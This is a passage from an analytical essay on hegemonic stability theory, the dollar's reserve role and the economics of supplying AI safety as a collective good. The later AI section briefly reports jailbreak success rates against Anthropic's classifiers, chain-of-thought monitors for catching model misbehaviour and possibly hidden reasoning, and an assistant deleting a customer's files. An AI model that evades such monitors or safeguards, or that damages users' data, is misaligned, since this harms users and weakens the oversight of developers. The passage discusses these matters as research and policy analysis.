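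Some of this building had started before Carney spoke. After Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the other eleven countries went ahead with most of the trade agreement. The European Union signed a deal with the South American bloc Mercosur three days before Carney's speech, but they had been negotiating it for about 25 years. American tariffs may have hastened the signing, but they did not inspire the deal.

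Countries have found it much harder to replace the dollar. Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?* (2026) reports from the Fund's figures that the dollar made up 56.70 per cent of foreign-currency reserves at the end of June 2026, down from 57.18 per cent three months earlier. Central banks had not sold dollars on balance and still held about $7.5 trillion, but they had added nearly $100 billion in euros, which raised the euro's share to 20.60 per cent. The renminbi's share was 2.11 per cent. The figures exclude gold, so they would not fully show a move from dollars into gold.

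Other figures suggest that foreigners are staying in the dollar. Foreign holdings of Treasury securities ended 2025 at $9.2 trillion, a year-end record, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation*. Setser and Etra think that reserve statistics get too much attention, because state banks and public pension funds now hold many of the dollars that central banks once held. Japan's government pension fund, for example, has $986 billion in foreign assets, nearly as much as the country's official reserves.

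The United States has therefore withdrawn from some institutions and become more coercive in trade, while the dollar system persists. A country can demand more from the users of its currency for a long time without losing them if they have no alternative, so continued use of the dollar is little evidence of whether they think the terms are fair. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that they will look for alternatives, but a payments network or a deep bond market takes many years to build.

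The change may matter most for emergency lending. Brookings reports that foreign central bankers have begun to ask whether the Federal Reserve would lend as freely in the next crisis as it did under Jerome Powell, whose term as chair ended in May 2026. The Atlantic Council notes that Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed him, does not think the Federal Reserve should be strictly independent in international finance.

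Pressure on the Federal Reserve can also favour a borrower. In August 2026 Bessent urged it to raise the $60 billion limit on each country's borrowing through the FIMA facility, and Japan then said it planned to borrow from the facility to support the yen. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objects that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet.

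The economist Robert McCauley has proposed that 14 central banks with large dollar holdings agree to lend dollars to one another. Together they have plenty of dollars, but they keep much of the money in Treasury securities, which they would have to sell during a panic. Brookings points out that such sales could disrupt the bond market so badly that the Federal Reserve would have to buy the securities.

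## Whether cooperation needs a single leader

Robert McCauley proposes that 14 central banks do together some of what the Federal Reserve now does alone. Kindleberger doubted that governments could manage such tasks without a leader. Snidal replied in 1985 that hegemonic stability theory assumes states can't act collectively, which is the point in dispute. If a few large states would gain from sharing the cost of a collective good, they could supply it after a hegemon's decline, and the result might be better for the group and more fairly divided.

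### Small groups that can replace a leader

A k-group is the smallest set of members that would gain from supplying the good together even if nobody else contributed. In a privileged group, that set has only one member.

In the worked example, a member needs a benefit share of about 0.447 to buy the good alone. Suppose the two largest members have 0.35 each. If either bought alone, its best choice would be three and a half units, which would cost 161.25 and bring it 122.50, so neither buys alone. Together they gain 70 from each unit and want seven units, which cost 345. If they split the cost equally, each pays 172.50 for a benefit of 245 and nets 72.50. The remaining members get a total of 210 in benefits without paying.

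Each of the two can make its payment conditional on the other's. If one withdraws, the other would lose money by continuing alone, so it stops too, and the one that withdrew loses its gain of 72.50. The two can still disagree about how to split the cost. Each gains as long as it pays less than 245, so a stubborn member might pay little more than 100.

Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, use game theory to show that several leaders can supply a good without a binding agreement, because each does best by contributing as long as the others contribute. Their model usually has more than one such outcome, with different countries contributing in each, and every country would rather others contributed. They use it to explain how the United States moved from leading alone after the Second World War to sharing the role with countries that had been free riding. Bailin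 (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, dates the change to the mid-1970s, when she thinks a group of great powers took over as hegemon.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, called Snidal's defence of his conclusion "ill-founded" but reached the same conclusion with their own model. They added that small states, and even the hegemon, may gain from the hegemon's decline.

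The worked example can show how a hegemon might gain when another member catches up. Suppose one member has a share of 0.6, a second has 0.2 and two others have 0.1 each. The first buys six units and nets 80, while the second gains 120 without paying. If the first two members' shares then become 0.4 each, neither will pay alone, but together they buy eight units for 420 and net 110 each. The former leader is 30 better off, and each small member gains 20. The rising member is worse off because it used to ride free.

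### Why larger groups find it harder

The deal between two members works because each needs the other. If three members each have a share of 0.3, all three together would buy nine units and net about 102 each. But any two would still gain from buying six units, and the third would get 180 without paying. The other two could threaten to stop unless it pays, but they would each lose 40 by stopping, so the third may not believe them.

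If ten members each have a share of 0.1, it takes five to supply the good. Those five each pay 45 for five units and receive a benefit of 50, for a net gain of 5, while each of the others receives 50 without paying. There are 252 ways to choose the five, and every member would prefer not to be chosen. The group may therefore spend a long time deciding who pays, even though almost any decision would benefit everybody.

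The start-up cost also matters if the 100 is spent only once but the good must be bought every year. After the two members with shares of 0.35 have spent the 100, either would buy three and a half units a year on its own. A member that stopped paying would then get 122.50 a year from its partner's purchases, exactly what it would net by continuing to pay half the bill for seven units, so it would no longer lose anything by withdrawing. The group would still get the good, but it might get only half as much.

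### Institutions that outlast their founders

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that a dominant state may be needed to create international institutions but denied that it must stay dominant for them to survive. He thought governments often fail to cooperate because bargaining takes so much time and effort and they can't easily tell whether others are keeping their promises. An institution gives them settled rules, a regular place to negotiate and information about one another's conduct. It also brings the same governments together repeatedly, so one that cheats may find the others less willing to make agreements with it in the next negotiation.

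Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to a country, and it can gain a further 15 a year by cheating until its partners notice. They then refuse to cooperate for two years, so it loses 20. Cheating leaves the country 5 worse off if they notice after one year, but 10 better off if they take two. An institution that halves the delay can therefore deter cheating without adding a penalty. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, give the trade agreement GATT as an example. It couldn't enforce its rules, but it made clear what members expected of one another.

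Governments that inherit an institution are spared the work of creating it, so they may keep one that they would not have founded. The eleven countries that stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership were in roughly this position, since the agreement had already been negotiated.

Keohane's evidence came largely from the 1970s. He admitted that the trade rules had eroded badly, but observed that "Trade wars have not taken place, despite economic distress" (quoted in Russett, 1985, *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*). A decade without a trade war is encouraging, but it doesn't show that institutions prevented one. The United States was also still by far the largest economy, so its influence may have helped prevent one.

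Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, formally model the idea that rules can outlast a hegemon. In each period the leading country chooses between trade under common rules and trade in which large countries use their size to get better terms. Carvalho and colleagues assume that a hegemon prefers rules, because much smaller countries would otherwise refuse to deal with it for fear of exploitation. A leader with a narrower lead does better in the short run without rules, but may keep them because it expects to lose its lead one day and doesn't want a successor to exploit it.

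In this model only a hegemon will create the rules, but later leaders may keep them. Whether they do depends on how hard rules are to create. If it is easy, each leader drops them when that suits it, knowing that a future hegemon can restore them. If it is very hard, nobody creates them. Rules last only if they are moderately hard to create, governments are patient, and the lead changes hands often enough. The last condition is demanding, since the lead has clearly passed from one country to another only once in two centuries.

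### What a larger leader does to an agreement

Keohane's argument is about what happens when a hegemon declines, whereas Stone and colleagues ask whether a strong hegemon helps cooperation in the first place. In their model, the leader chooses which countries should contribute to a collective good and demands the same effort from each, which one can think of as a percentage of national income. A country of size w that makes effort a adds w × aᵇ to the supply and bears a burden of aᶜ. Because b is less than 1 and c is greater than 1, each additional unit of effort adds less to the supply and more to the burden than the one before.

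If a country fails to contribute, all the others stop for a fixed number of rounds and then resume. A small country is tempted to cheat because it bears the same burden as a large one but adds less to the supply, so it loses less of the good by not contributing. The more the leader demands, the larger a country has to be before contributing is worthwhile, so the leader can ask a little of many countries or a lot of a few.

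As Olson expected, a larger leader also finds it harder to discipline small countries, because they know it would rather let one of them free-ride than stop supplying the good.

Stone and colleagues ran their model on thousands of randomly generated worlds, keeping the combined size of the other countries at 2 and raising the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. The table gives the average results for worlds with many small countries and for worlds with fewer, larger ones.

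| Type of world | Leader's size | Effort demanded | Contributors' share of the other countries' combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small countries | 0.65 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Many small countries | 1.00 | 2.86 | 32% |
| Fewer, larger countries | 0.65 | 5.04 | 62% |
| Fewer, larger countries | 1.00 | 7.40 | 54% |

Larger leaders demand more from fewer countries. Stone and colleagues therefore think scholars have been explaining the wrong thing, because cooperation gets easier and spreads to more countries after a hegemon declines. But it also gets shallower. Putting these averages into their formula suggests that the total supply of the good is more than 50% larger under the larger leader. Some of this increase comes from the leader being larger, but most comes from the greater effort it demands. For a good such as emergency lending, the total may matter more than the number of lenders.

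The results also depend on every contributor making the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a leader who could set each country's quota separately could get every country to take part. They find this unrealistic because international agreements usually follow general rules. NATO's 2 per cent target fits their assumption well, but GATT's first tariff cuts, which countries negotiated product by product, do not.

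Larger leaders are more likely to exclude free riders when they can do so easily. Stone and colleagues point out that the United States preferred deals with one country at a time in the 1930s, when it was already the dominant industrial power. When exclusion is too difficult or risky, a large leader has the most reason to build institutions, because it suffers most from free riding. Stone and colleagues attribute the open institutions of the 1940s to the Soviet threat, which made it dangerous to leave allies out. This explanation fits the Marshall Plan better than the International Monetary Fund, which White was already planning in 1942.

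### Tests on trade

Krasner made the first systematic test in 1976. He judged a country's power by factors such as income per head, total output, and shares of world trade and investment. *Hegemonic stability theory*, which he wrote with Michael Webb in 1989, lists his three measures of openness. Trade is more open when it is larger relative to national income, when tariffs are lower, and when less of it takes place within regions that join rich and poor countries, such as an empire and its colonies.

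Krasner himself concluded that the distribution of power explained the pattern of trade in 1820–79, 1880–1900 and 1945–60, but did not fully explain it in 1900–13, 1919–39 or after 1960. Between the wars the United States was large enough to lead but kept its tariffs high. Krasner suggested that governments stick to old policies until a crisis forces them to change. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any date of policy change fits the theory if the delay can be long enough.

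Britain's record also supports the theory less than it first appears to. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, found that Britain generally didn't behave as the theory says a hegemon should. He instead explained tariff changes by a "political business cycle", linking them to economic conditions and domestic politics. Other countries didn't all follow Britain towards free trade, either. *How much trade liberalization was there in the world before and after Cobden-Chevalier?* notes that American tariffs on manufactured goods rose in the mid-19th century while many European ones were falling.

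Webb and Krasner tested the theory's main prediction from the 1970s, that trade would become less open as American power declined. The table gives some of their figures. The trade rows show exports plus imports as a percentage of each country's output.

| Measure | Early 1950s | 1970 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of the rich (OECD) countries' output | 57.7 | 40.4 | 39.8 |
| American trade | 9.8 | 11.2 | 21.7 |
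| West German trade | 29.4 | 40.1 | 57.5 |
| French trade | 28.6 | 32.2 | 41.6 |
| Japanese trade | 23.2 | 20.3 | 21.6 |

In most of these countries, trade grew faster relative to output after the American share had fallen than while it was falling. World trade grew about 1.4 times as fast as output in the 1980s, compared with 1.2 times in the early 1950s. Lending across borders grew much faster still, with net international bank credit rising from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985.

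The trade figures don't measure policy directly, because trade can also grow when shipping gets cheaper. Tariffs had fallen very low, but governments were turning to quotas and other barriers. The share of manufactured goods bought in the rich countries that was covered by these barriers rose from 20 per cent in 1980 to 30 per cent in 1983. Webb and Krasner still concluded that one version of the theory was wrong. It held that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States was no longer one, but the world economy had been too open and had done too well for both claims to be true.

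A more recent test gives the theory more support. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, argue that a hegemon promotes trade by getting countries to align policies such as product standards and tax rules, which makes it cheaper to do business across borders. A country that adopts the hegemon's rules can also trade more easily with every other country that has adopted them, so the hegemon may draw countries in without threatening them. Countries whose preferences differ most from the hegemon's can end up worse off, but may still join because everyone else has.

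Broner and colleagues collected 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 and used them to measure how closely countries' policies were aligned. Powerful countries signed a disproportionately large number of them. Pairs of countries with more treaties between them traded more, even after allowing for tariffs and trade agreements, and a rise in treaties tended to come before a rise in trade. Two countries that had each signed many treaties with the same hegemon also traded more with each other than the treaties between them would predict.

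These findings support the idea that a leading country affects how others trade, but they don't show that trade needs one. Broner and colleagues also report that treaty-making has declined since the early 2000s by a proportion comparable to its collapse in the two world wars. World trade hasn't collapsed in the same way, and governments may be signing fewer treaties partly because they have already settled so much.

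### Two hegemons

Nearly all tests of the theory depend on two hegemons, Britain and the United States, even when the data include seventy-seven thousand treaties. Covering more countries or years adds detail about each hegemon's period but doesn't add another hegemon. Steamships and the gold standard spread during Britain's period, and the Cold War divided the world during America's, so it is hard to tell how much either leader contributed to cooperation. If McKeown is right about Britain, the United States is the only case.

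Scholars also have some freedom in dating the cases. Krasner put the start of serious American decline as early as 1960, Gilpin after the mid-1960s, and Kindleberger between 1963 and 1971. With so few cases, moving a date by ten years can turn a failure for the theory into a success. Webb and Krasner thought that allowing for delays between a loss of power and its effects might save the theory, but noted that nobody had worked out how long the delays should be.

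### Whether American power had declined

Others objected that American hegemony hadn't ended, so the effects of its end couldn't be tested. Russett distinguished a country's resources from its control over outcomes. American resources had shrunk relative to everyone else's, but he thought the United States still largely got the results it wanted, especially in security. His reasons were that many of the goods it supplied were private ones that benefited Americans in particular, and that the spread of American culture made other people want much of what Americans wanted.

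Russett could find only one other writer who strongly emphasized the continuity of American power, the British political economist Susan Strange. She argued that the United States had kept its structural power, meaning the power to shape the conditions in which others have to act. She thought it still had this power in security, production, finance and knowledge, whatever had happened to its share of world output. In her view, the disorder of the 1970s and 1980s came from how the United States used its power, not from a loss of it. For example, the United States changed the monetary system on its own when Nixon stopped selling gold in 1971, and everyone else had to adapt.

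Webb and Krasner's figures partly support both sides. The American share of rich countries' output fell by nearly a third between 1953 and 1970 and then hardly changed. The American share of the world's monetary reserves fell from half in 1950 to 15.5 per cent in 1970, but a country that issues the main reserve currency needs fewer reserves. In the early 1980s the United States could still arrange emergency lending for indebted countries such as Mexico.

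Russett's distinction is useful, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a country that wants an open world economy counts as a hegemon whenever it gets one, then an open world economy will always appear to have a hegemon. A test has to measure power separately from the results that power is supposed to explain. On measures such as output and trade shares, American power had declined a good deal from an exceptional peak but was still greater than any rival's.

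### The Kindleberger trap

In 2017 the political scientist Joseph Nye gave the name "Kindleberger trap" to the danger that a rising power will not supply the collective goods that a declining one once did. His example was the United States in the 1930s. He worried that China might also do too little, whereas most warnings about China were about its growing strength.

The earlier example of two members with shares of 0.4 shows why a rising power might hesitate. It got 120 for free under the old leader and would net 110 by sharing the cost. Sharing is better if the old leader would otherwise stop, since the rising power would then get nothing. But it may reasonably expect the old leader to carry on, particularly if the start-up costs were paid long ago. Each may then wait for the other to pay while the supply shrinks.

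A rising power may also dislike the collective good that the current leader supplies. In Broner and colleagues' model, a rising hegemon with different preferences may drop the old leader's policies and adopt its own. Other countries can then no longer align with both powers, so the world may split into blocs. This danger is separate from free riding, and asking China to contribute more to upholding American rules would not remove it.

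Carvalho and colleagues find that common rules often fare worse in a world with two leading countries than in one with several smaller ones. Each of the two is large enough to gain by using its market power, and each may leave the other to uphold the rules. But if upholding the rules takes both countries, neither can free ride on the other, and they can often still cooperate. David Lake, whom Webb and Krasner cite, likewise thought that two dominant countries could keep an economy open.

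China's record only partly fits the trap. It has become one of the largest contributors to United Nations peacekeeping and a major lender to poor countries, but it has been much less willing to open its financial markets far enough for the renminbi to replace the dollar. Carvalho and colleagues judge that the United States no longer seems willing to underwrite a system of trade rules and that China has shown no desire to take over.

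### Which version of the theory survives

The claim that an open world economy can't last without a dominant state is hard to defend. It doesn't follow from Olson's reasoning, because a k-group, a few states that together gain enough to supply the good themselves, can do so without a single leader. Trade also kept growing after 1970. Anyone who replies that the United States was still a hegemon in that period has to accept that the predictions of decline were wrong, and that the theory has had no clear test since the 1930s.

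There is better support for the more limited claim that a dominant state makes it easier to start expensive undertakings, for example in the history of the European Payments Union and the International Monetary Fund. Once such institutions exist, smaller groups can often keep them going. Even the more limited claim has exceptions, such as the gold standard, which spread without a founder.

The coercive version fits large leaders who can exclude free riders. Kindleberger's own version is strongest where speed and quantity matter most. A group of countries can negotiate tariffs for years without much harm, but a bank that runs out of dollars needs more within days.

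## Which AI safety goods one actor can supply alone

Emergency loans add up dollar for dollar, so several lenders can together supply what one lender could. Many other collective goods don't add up this way. Three half-finished methods for controlling an AI model don't amount to one finished method, and if nine out of ten developers refrain from building a dangerous system, the tenth may still build it.

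"AI safety" covers several goods of these different kinds: research, tests, secure computers, and agreements not to build certain things. All are meant to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. One rich firm or state can supply some of these goods for everybody, but the others require cooperation no matter how much it spends.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways separate efforts can combine into a collective good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. Protection is a summation good if the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work. It is a weakest-link good if the enemy can attack the wall at its lowest point, so that the smallest effort sets the level of protection. It is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest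 matters, so that the largest effort sets the level.

Suppose three developers put 5, 3 and 1 units of effort into a safety good. The table shows how much of the good they get and how that changes if one of them does more.

| How efforts combine | Efforts of 5, 3 and 1 | Largest effort rises to 10 | Smallest effort rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Best-shot | 5 | 10 | 5 |
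| Weakest-link | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Varian's model has two parties, each weighing its own benefit and cost. For a summation or best-shot good, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides. For a weakest-link good, the party with the lower ratio sets the level, because the other gains nothing by doing more. Free riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good, since a party that does less also lowers its own protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirm the theory's prediction that free riding is lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods.

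A best-shot good may also come from an actor that isn't the cheapest supplier. Suppose a government values a safety method at $90 million and could develop it for $60 million. A firm with better access to the models could develop it for $30 million, but values it at only $20 million. Without a payment between them, the government develops the method itself. Both are better off if the government pays the firm $40 million to do it.

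A leader can sometimes raise a weakest-link good by paying the laggards. Suppose the five members of the worked example face no start-up cost, but each must build its own stretch of wall. A height of T costs each builder 5T² and is worth 60T to the largest member and 10T to each of the others. The small members want a height of 1, so the largest builds no higher and nets 55. At a height of 2, which is best for the group, the largest would net 100, but each small member would net nothing instead of 5. The largest can pay each small member 6 to build to that height and still net 76. Such payments fail when a laggard would lose more by cooperating than the leader would gain.

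### Sorting the main candidates

Seven goods come up often in discussions of AI safety. Most have parts that combine in different ways, so the table lists the parts separately.

| Good | How efforts combine | What one actor can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Best-shot for a breakthrough, summation for gradual progress | Pay for the research and publish it |
| Evaluation tools | Best-shot for each test, summation across tests | Build the tests and publish them |
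| Discovery of software flaws | Best-shot for each flaw, summation across flaws | Pay for the search and report the results |
| Patching of those flaws | Best-shot to write a patch, often weakest-link to install it | Write the patch |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest-link among developers with equally dangerous models | Protect its own weights |
| Restraint in development | Weakest-link among capable developers | Delay a dangerous system by the length of its lead |
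| Verification of agreements | Best-shot to invent methods, weakest-link to admit inspectors | Develop the methods and pay the inspectors |

Alignment methods are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend. Once somebody publishes a technique that works, rediscovering it adds nothing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which applies lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health to AI, treats fundamental advances of this kind as best-shot goods. Ordinary research is closer to a summation good, because many small results build on one another, but one rich actor can pay for that too.

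Evaluation tools test what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI has published data and code for testing whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Other developers can run these tests without having to design them. Some of OpenAI's tests use private or restricted data, so this good is partly excludable. A common standard for passing is harder to supply. Blomquist and colleagues class such standards as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation, because developers may otherwise move to countries with easier rules.

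Attackers break into computers through flaws in software, and an AI model that can write programs can also search them for flaws. Each flaw has to be found only once, and a single actor can pay to search the programs that everybody uses. But that actor can also keep the flaws secret and use them in its own attacks, so its search protects others only if it reports the flaws to someone who will fix them.

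One team can write a patch, but the owners of the affected computers have to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a Windows flaw, and two months later the WannaCry worm spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed it. On a shared network, one unpatched machine may let an attacker reach the rest. Automatic updates make installation the supplier's job, which brings patching closer to a best-shot good.

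A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If five developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to rob only the least secure, so protection against theft is a weakest-link good. When one developer is far ahead, its own security matters most, and it can supply this protection alone until others catch up. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since the weights are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors.

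Restraint means not training or releasing a system that a developer could build. If a single such system could cause a disaster, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious developer able to build it. A leader that is six months ahead and stops for a year delays the system by only six months if the runner-up keeps going. Restraint by only some developers is worth more if the danger grows with the number of such systems, because each system left unbuilt reduces it. But a leader would have to pay a lot for everyone's restraint if each developer expects to make a fortune by continuing.

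*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor is more likely to cause harm by mistake when more well-meaning actors decide separately. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 41 per cent.

An agreement on restraint requires a way to check that its members comply. One actor could invent the necessary instruments and pay every inspector's salary, but it can't open another country's data centres to inspection. A single site closed to inspectors may be enough to hide a forbidden project. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement in papers on race incentives that competition undermines precautions. The main disagreement it found was over whether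 cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable.

A single actor can finance alignment methods, evaluation tools and the search for software flaws, but it can't supply restraint if even one other capable developer refuses to hold back.

### A free method can be expensive to use

Publishing an alignment method lets other developers learn it, but the method protects people only when developers use it. Using it can require computing power or engineers' time, or lower the model's quality. Each developer decides whether to accept these drawbacks, so a published method may protect only the users of the firm that invented it.

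Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

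Anthropic then replaced the separate filters with one that reads each answer together with the request. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human tests but required 50 per cent more computing. To reduce that, Anthropic added a lighter first check, which reuses calculations the model has already made while answering and sends only suspicious exchanges to the full filter. The company estimates the extra computing at about 1 per cent, and during a month of use the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on this version, describes the reduction in computing as a requirement for using the system in products.

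Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on running its models, and the filters would prevent $100 million of expected harm, $20 million of it to the developer itself. If the filters add 23.7 per cent to that spending, they cost $47.4 million, so the developer leaves them out, although society would gain from them. If they add only 1 per cent, or $2 million, the developer uses them because they save it more than they cost. A leader that wants others to adopt a safeguard may therefore do more good by making it cheaper than by making it stronger.

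These are Anthropic's own figures for its models. A rival would have to build its own version of the first check, because that check reads the internal workings of one particular model.

Other safeguards have greater drawbacks. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that consults a safety-trained model while another model is writing its answer. The simplest setting provides about 80 per cent of the safety gain at roughly 2 times overhead, and the default setting needs roughly 5 times. In the same paper's tests, LlamaGuard filters, which developers can download free, raised refusals to about 34.5 per cent on a set of harmless requests that are easy to mistake for dangerous ones. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals because most of their requests are not like this.

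A one-time cost is easier for a developer to bear than one that grows with every user. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes a defence against people who retrain a model to make it harmful. Each step of the safety training takes about four passes through the model instead of one, but running the finished model takes no more compute than before.

Safety training can also make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that later safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several remedies reduce this loss, though a slight one remains. The loss may also be larger in some languages than others, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) proposes measuring it in each language by comparing the model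 with the same model without safety training.

Even making a model easier to supervise may take more computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax".

There is some evidence that developers and researchers reuse published safety work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a constitutional classifier with open weights, which anyone can download and run. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies published monitoring tests to DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts text in blocks rather than strictly one word at a time. The model was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, though the researchers suspect some of its reasoning stays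 hidden.

Tests probably spread more easily than safeguards, since a developer can run a test once without slowing its product. But the developer can still ignore a bad result. Neither HaloGuard nor the DiffusionGemma study shows a leading developer accepting a large, continuing burden because a rival had published a good method.

### What customers will pay for

Developers have a private reason to make their models reliable, because they lose revenue when customers leave. A business that pays for a coding assistant will look for another supplier if the assistant deletes its files. As in Sandler's joint-product model of alliances, paying for a private benefit can also produce a collective one. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more accurately brings in customers and may also make a serious accident less likely.

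Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of other people. A biologist with a legitimate question gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and she is worse off whenever it refuses her by mistake. Customers also can't easily judge protection against rare disasters. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year will seem as reliable to nearly all its users as a model with no such risk.

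The market therefore tends to undersupply protection for people who aren't customers, protection against rare disasters, and research that is as useful to rivals as to the firm that pays for it. Firms also have little reason to spend money making their rivals' models safer.

AI developers share an interest in their industry's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, much as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt nuclear power. Because a developer that cuts corners keeps the savings while its competitors bear most of the damage, the paper predicts that developers will take much less care than would be efficient. It suggests that compulsory insurance might raise the industry's profits by preventing such an accident. These predictions are based on incentives, and nobody has yet measured how much a disaster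 at one AI firm would hurt the others.

The law can make careless firms pay for harm to others, but the right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. For a summation good, Varian finds that the party able to prevent a failure most cheaply should bear everyone's losses. For a weakest-link good, if the other parties are always compensated, they have no reason to take care, and their carelessness then causes the failure. He recommends a negligence rule for this case, under which a party pays only if it took less care than the law required.

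### The global public good argument

Blomquist and colleagues examine whether governments should treat AI safety as a global public good, as many people treat a stable climate. They reason that a company pays for its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits, so it spends too little. States have a similar problem, and may also fear that a rival will spend on offensive AI instead. Calling safety a global public good could help justify public funding and international coordination.

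The paper suggests a version of Olson's privileged group, in which a great power might supply some safety for its own reasons, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve its interests and preserve its technological lead. Other countries could still benefit. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them, which would undo some of that benefit. They don't estimate what any state would gain or give up, so the paper shows how a privileged group could arise but doesn't establish that one exists.

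Blomquist and colleagues place particular responsibility on the leading developers and the states with disproportionate power over AI. They acknowledge that the label could weaken this responsibility, because no particular actor may seem responsible for a task that belongs to the whole world. They respond by matching the remedy to the problem, so that governments don't spend years negotiating a treaty on something a single firm can do, or concentrate on individual firms when a measure works only if countries coordinate.

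The label "collective good" fits some of these goods better than others. A low risk of disaster benefits everybody, but computing power and skilled researchers are private goods, and a firm can keep a method secret. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish safety itself from the tools that produce it.

Firms may do less safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that states jointly fund a large research project. The project would publish its safety findings, while its members would jointly own the commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. In Olson's terms, those inventions would be selective incentives to join.

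Countries that use AI but don't develop the most advanced systems may also object that safety rules are a way for rich countries to slow others' development, as some did about limits on carbon emissions. Critics of the public-good approach add that it treats the problem as a market failure and can neglect who has access to the technology and who writes the rules. A leader that pays for safety could still use the rules to protect its own firms.

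The most awkward objection for a leader is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding how a model works can make it safer, but they can also help a developer build a more powerful one. A developer may even present ordinary improvements as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues recommend separating out work that would help a rival little, such as procedures for responding to accidents, and passing more sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries. A leader still has a reason to withhold some of the most useful research, because publishing it would help competitors catch up.

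## How a lead changes an AI developer's incentives

A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a model and still release it first, while one a week ahead can't. Some people therefore hope for a clear leader in AI, because it could take the time to be careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle the most capable system it has built. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) Safety research raises the level of capability a developer can handle, but it takes time, and a developer under pressure may not wait for it.

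A lead makes waiting cheaper, but it doesn't make the developer care more about other people's losses.

### The leader's share of an accident

A precaution against an accident that would harm everyone is a collective good, so Olson's inequality applies. The leader takes the precaution if its share of the benefit, F, exceeds C/V, the cost of the precaution divided by its value to the whole group. A lead mainly affects C, because much of the cost of waiting is the risk of losing first place.

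Suppose an accident would cost the world $10 trillion. The leading developer's share of that loss would be 0.025, or $250 billion, the value of its business. Three more months of testing would cut the chance of the accident by 2 percentage points, which is worth $200 billion to the world and $5 billion to the developer. The delay would cost the developer $1 billion in sales and reduce its chance of being first, a prize worth $300 billion to it.

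| | Rival weeks behind | Rival a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the developer's chance of winning | 10 points | 1 point |
| Total cost of waiting | $31 billion | $4 billion |
| C/V | 0.155 | 0.02 |
| Does the developer wait? | No | Yes |

The world gains from the delay in both cases, because a prize isn't lost to the world when another firm wins it. But the developer waits only when its rival is far behind. Even then, it ignores 97.5 per cent of the damage and would refuse a delay that cost it $6 billion.

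The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

If an AI accident would kill everyone, the developer's own staff have as much to lose as anyone else. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but less reason to stop if they expect a rival to cause the same accident anyway.

### Racing to the precipice

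*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

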